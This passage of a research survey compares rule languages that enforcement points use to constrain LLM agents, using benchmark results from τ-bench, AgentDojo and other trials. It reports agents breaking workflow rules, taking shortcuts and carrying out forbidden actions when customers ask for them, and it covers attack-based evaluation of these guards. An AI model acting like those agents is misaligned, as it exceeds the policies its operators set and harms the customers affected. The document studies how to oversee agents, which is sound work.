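Their test also has a weakness. They present it as evidence of broad coverage that the Cedar rules stopped all 89 of the original runs in which an unguarded agent tried to write to a record, but a single rule against all writes would have stopped the same 89. The two rules that require the user's confirmation each refused 416 writes, more than any other rule. The recordings probably contain no user who could have confirmed anything, like the AgentDojo recordings without approvals that Kekatos and colleagues used.

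#### Other collections of rules

*Agentproof* (2026) presents a checker for agent workflows. Its developers wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy and software deployment, and all 15 fit into seven simple temporal forms, with no nested operators and none about the past. The paper prints five of them. One, a ban on deleting database tables, concerns a single call. The other four say that one step must eventually follow another, including this one:

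```
tool:deploy -> F tool:approve
```

`F` means `eventually`, so on the usual reading this rule accepts a deployment that somebody approves afterwards. If the approval has to come first, the rule needs the form of R2. The result is therefore weak evidence that companies don't need past-time operators, especially because the same people designed the language and chose the policies.

Other papers describe what policies require but don't count clauses. *VIGIL* (2026), which checks agents against the written instructions in their skills, reports that requirements typically demand one step before another and often require two steps to use the same value. *LEANGUARD* gives the example of a policy that lets an agent write to a resource only after reading it.

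AWS's service for drafting Dogwood rules from company documents sets aside rules it cannot express. AWS's examples include a ban on weekend wire transfers and a rule about redacting a Social Security number. AWS chose them to explain the service, so they don't show how common such rules are.

#### The retail policy of τ²-bench

How many clauses need history also depends on what data the enforcement point can look up. The τ²-bench policy for an online shop's agent is a good example because the shop's database already records much of what has happened to an order. The table applies the two-history test to this policy, assuming that the enforcement point can read the shop's current records. The benchmark does not classify the clauses this way, and another reader might divide some of them differently.

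| What the verdict needs | Clauses | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the shop's current records | Cancel or modify only pending orders (2); return or exchange only delivered orders (2); modify items or exchange only once per order (2); replace an item only with an available version of the same product, when modifying or exchanging (2); accept a gift card only if it covers the cost, in three situations (3); cancel only for one of two reasons; switch only to a different payment method; refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card | 14 |
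| Earlier events | Identify the customer first; serve one customer per conversation; obtain confirmation before each change; check an order's status before acting on it | 4 |
| Something the agent must still do | After transferring a customer to a human, tell the customer | 1 |
| Judgement, wording or the form of a reply | Invent nothing and give no opinions; transfer only requests outside the agent's powers; remind customers to name all the items; make one call at a time, with no message alongside | 4 |

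Four of the 23 clauses depend on earlier events, or five if the duty is counted. This count understates the importance of history, because the identity clause covers almost every call and the confirmation clause covers every change to the database, while the gift-card clauses matter only when someone pays with a gift card.

If the enforcement point couldn't read the shop's records, the two once-per-order clauses would also need history. Access to those records would not have prevented most of the forbidden address changes that Palumbo and colleagues observed, because the agents made them in the same batch as the item modification.

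### How often agents break the rules

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports tests of Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The researchers added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which a simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with an unguarded agent, the judging model DynaGuard, and AgentSpec, a rule language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions and a response, such as blocking the call.

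The table shows results for the open model Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks, averaged over three trials. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Guard | Retail, policy followed | Retail, task completed | Airline, policy followed | Airline, task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
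| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C's 100% score follows largely from its design. The researchers prove that every call it returns satisfies its formulas, so a perfect score shows that the formulas agree with the scoring, not that agents behave better. Task completion is more informative. Agent-C's completion rate was 16 points higher than AgentSpec's on the retail tasks and 3 points lower on the airline tasks. Agent-C took 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

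Without a guard, stronger models broke fewer rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of the retail tasks and 70% of the airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 92% and 71%. Agent-C raised their task completion by 1.5 to 4.8 points, but it helped them most on the adversarial tasks. In the 17 adversarial retail tasks, Sonnet 4.5 without a guard followed the policy in only 4 and carried out the forbidden action in 5, while Agent-C prevented all violations. The trials didn't include 2026 models, which may need less help on ordinary tasks.

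Elkoussy and Perez studied which rules agents break. They built 12 workflow templates from tools that do simple arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so the correct sequence of calls is always known. The tasks have five levels of difficulty and need between 2 and 50 calls. A run's compliance score is the weighted share of the rules it satisfied, from 0 to 1. They ran each of seven models 360 times per setting.

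Without enforcement, the models satisfied 86% to 98% of the rules about how often to call each tool, but only 11% to 69% of those about the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of its runs but satisfied 15% of the order rules. Elkoussy and Perez attribute many of these failures to shortcuts, such as sending calls together that should come one after another. Checking order requires a record of earlier calls, so this result favours temporal languages. But the rules require each agent to follow one known sequence closely, whereas a company's policy usually leaves the agent more freedom.

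### What happens after a refusal

Elkoussy and Perez compared three ways of using the same rules. In the baseline, the agent runs freely and the rules are used only to score the result. In "block-and-warn", the enforcement point refuses a call that breaks a rule and explains why, but allows the call if the agent repeats it unchanged. In "soft-block", the enforcement point ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

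| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the two that got worse already had the highest baseline scores. The paper's text says soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but its table shows this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. The average scores across all seven models were 0.76 for the baseline, 0.85 for block-and-warn and 0.75 for soft-block.

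Forced termination lowers the score because the agent can't complete its remaining steps. The warnings work even though an agent can override them by repeating the call, which the models rarely did. The rate of correct answers rose much less than compliance, by 1.9 points on average with block-and-warn.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the same rules to train a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a reward based mainly on the compliance score. On 39 tasks from two templates left out of training, the share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and the compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80.

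#### Advice along with the refusal

To test whether MENTOR's suggestions help, Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five runs. This demanding measure suits a company that repeats the same workflow every day. They compared MENTOR with DynaGuard, AgentSpec and Progent, whose rules check each call's own arguments. A language model may rewrite Progent's rules after each allowed call.

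The researchers ran these comparisons on MANTRA, their own benchmark of written procedures. On its Operations tasks, which include installing software, the open model Gemma 4 passed 51% without a guard, 28% with DynaGuard, 47% with Progent, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR.

The team also checked whether AgentSpec did worse only because of how its rules were written. They had Claude Opus 5 write AgentSpec rules in two ways, with AgentSpec's own method and with the procedure MENTOR uses for its formulas. The table averages the results over four open models. A task again counts only if the agent passed all five runs.

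| Tasks | No guard | AgentSpec, its own method | AgentSpec, MENTOR's procedure | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 36% | 43% | 38% | 56% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 38% | 26% | 33% | 51% |
| τ²-bench retail | 17% | 25% | 22% | 29% |
| τ²-bench airline | 38% | 33% | 39% | 53% |

Across all four sets, AgentSpec helped little or not at all. It can express rules about order, because its rules can read earlier calls and their results. In one task that required an economy flight, it blocked a business-class request in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR instead suggested the same call with `travel_class="economy"`.

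Progent's rules were the closest to a stateless policy and made little difference to the results. Averaged over the four models and four sets of tasks, agents passed 46% of single runs both with Progent and without any guard. They passed 51% with AgentSpec and 65% with MENTOR.

Anand and colleagues also tested MENTOR on two domains of AgentOrca, a benchmark now called SOPBench, but didn't run the other guards there. Without a guard, the four open models passed 0% to 82% of the bank tasks and 0% to 87% of the healthcare tasks in all five runs. With MENTOR's advice, they passed 76% to 90% of the bank tasks and 82% to 92% of the healthcare tasks. The weakest model, Llama 3.1, went from 0% in both domains to 76% on the bank tasks and 85% on the healthcare tasks.

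### Why these results do not rank the languages

The systems in these tables differ in ways unrelated to what their languages can express, and some of these differences have large effects. The tables therefore don't reliably rank the languages, even though they seem to put Progent's stateless rules at the bottom and LTLf near the top.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* tests Agent-C with the same rules applied in two ways. With the small model Qwen3-8B, Agent-C completed 42.1% of the retail tasks when it corrected the model during generation, and 36.5% when it rejected finished calls and had the model generate new ones. AgentSpec completed 29.4%. Almost half of Agent-C's lead over AgentSpec on these tasks therefore came from how it applied the rules. Some of the rest may come from access to data, because Agent-C's rules can check who owns an order in the shop's records. An ordinary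 Cedar policy could use that data too.

MENTOR's results also depend on its labeller, the language model that turns text into events. Anand and colleagues replaced the labeller and left the formulas unchanged. On the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks, an agent running on Qwen3 passed all three runs in 80% of tasks with GPT-4.1 as the labeller, but in 2% with Llama 3.1. On the τ²-bench retail tasks, the choice of labeller made little difference.

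The agent's results also depend on which model writes the formulas. In the Operations tasks, the same agent passed all three runs in 64% of tasks with formulas from Claude Opus 5 and in 34% with formulas from Claude Sonnet. Both models wrote in MENTOR's language, so the 30-point gap does not come from a difference in expressiveness.

Progent shows the same problem. Its generated rule for flights required only that the travel class be economy, business or first, which allows every class. A stateless language can express a stricter rule, so part of Progent's poor result comes from weak rules rather than the limits of the language.

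#### What the benchmarks can detect

A benchmark can also hide the benefit of a richer language. Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench (unrelated to SOPBench) out of their main results because its scoring ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-registration tasks, an agent looks up facts such as a patient's insurance status and then passes them to a registration tool. The test version of that tool returns the right answer whatever it receives. In 68% of an unguarded Qwen3 agent's runs that were scored as successful, the agent had registered the patient with values that didn't match its own lookups.

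SOP-Bench can't detect those errors, which break the kind of rule that variables in first-order temporal logic are meant to express. τ-bench does take arguments into account, but each of its conversations involves only one customer. So on ordinary tasks, a version of R2 that let the agent unlock any account after any identity check would probably do about as well as the correct one.

The arithmetic tools in the AgentLTL trial never fail, return ambiguous text or take money. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the results may not carry over to noisier systems. The trial's scores come from the same rules that the enforcement point applies, so they can't reveal a rule that misstates the procedure.

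Some of the samples are small. In the adversarial τ-bench tests, each of the 17 tasks accounts for almost six points. The standard errors in the MENTOR tables are often six to eight points, so many of the smaller gaps between guards could be due to chance.

### A trial that would test the language

To isolate expressiveness, an experimenter would keep the agent, the tasks, the enforcement point, the event log and the refusal message the same and change only what the rules may refer to. For the bank's policy, there could be five versions:

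| Version | What its rules can use | Clauses it can express in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | The request and account data, with no record of earlier calls | R1 |
| LTL | The order of yes-or-no events | R1, R6 |
| First-order | Also customers, payees and confirmation identifiers | R1, R2, R6 |
| Metric | Also time windows | R1, R2, R3, R6 |
| With aggregation | Also counts and sums | R1 to R6 |

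The metric version could also express R4, though less conveniently, and R7 depends on the host program. The experimenter would have to decide beforehand how to handle a clause that a version can't express. For example, a stateless version of R2 can either refuse every account read, which blocks permitted reads, or allow every one, which lets forbidden reads through. Running both would show the range of results.

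The tasks should include pairs like those in the two-history test. They would need sessions with two customers, repeated payments and parallel calls. People who had read the policy but not the formulas would decide the correct verdict for each request. The results should report wrongly allowed calls, wrongly refused calls and task completion separately.

Stateless rules are bound to make errors on these pairs. The trial would show how often agents meet such situations, whether the errors have any consequences, and whether rule authors make more mistakes in the richer languages. To compare the authors' mistakes, each version needs two sets of rules, one that experts have checked and one that a model has drafted from the policy document.

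Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. If agents completed about half their tasks under each language, it would take about 800 tasks per language for a five-point difference to equal two standard errors, because √(2 × 0.25 / 800) = 0.025. Running the same tasks under every language would reduce the number needed.

#### The closest existing trial

No published trial seems to have this design. The closest is a trial at Google reported in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent begins. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, a pattern that defines which sequences are allowed. It can also store the result of a call and compare later arguments with it. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions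 first and then allows a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

They compared these policies with stateless ones that only list the tools the agent may use. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal, rather than planting malicious text and seeing whether the agent would follow it.

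| Benchmark | Attacks | Stopped by the tool list | Stopped by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks under the stricter policies. On AgentDojo, they completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy, and 0 to 2 fewer with the tool list. Sapien sometimes blocked legitimate calls because the model that wrote the policy had guessed a data format or a hotel's name wrongly.

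The gap between the two kinds of policy can't be attributed to history alone. Sapien's policy writer checks and corrects its first draft, while the model that writes the tool list gets only one attempt. Tiffany and colleagues also wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools the task needs, and a list of tool names is poorly suited to stopping such attacks.

The tool list also ignores arguments, which a stateless language can check. The trial would need a third kind of policy that, like a Cedar policy, checks the arguments of each call but not earlier calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", such a policy could block a payment to another company, but not a payment to Acme for an amount the agent had made up.
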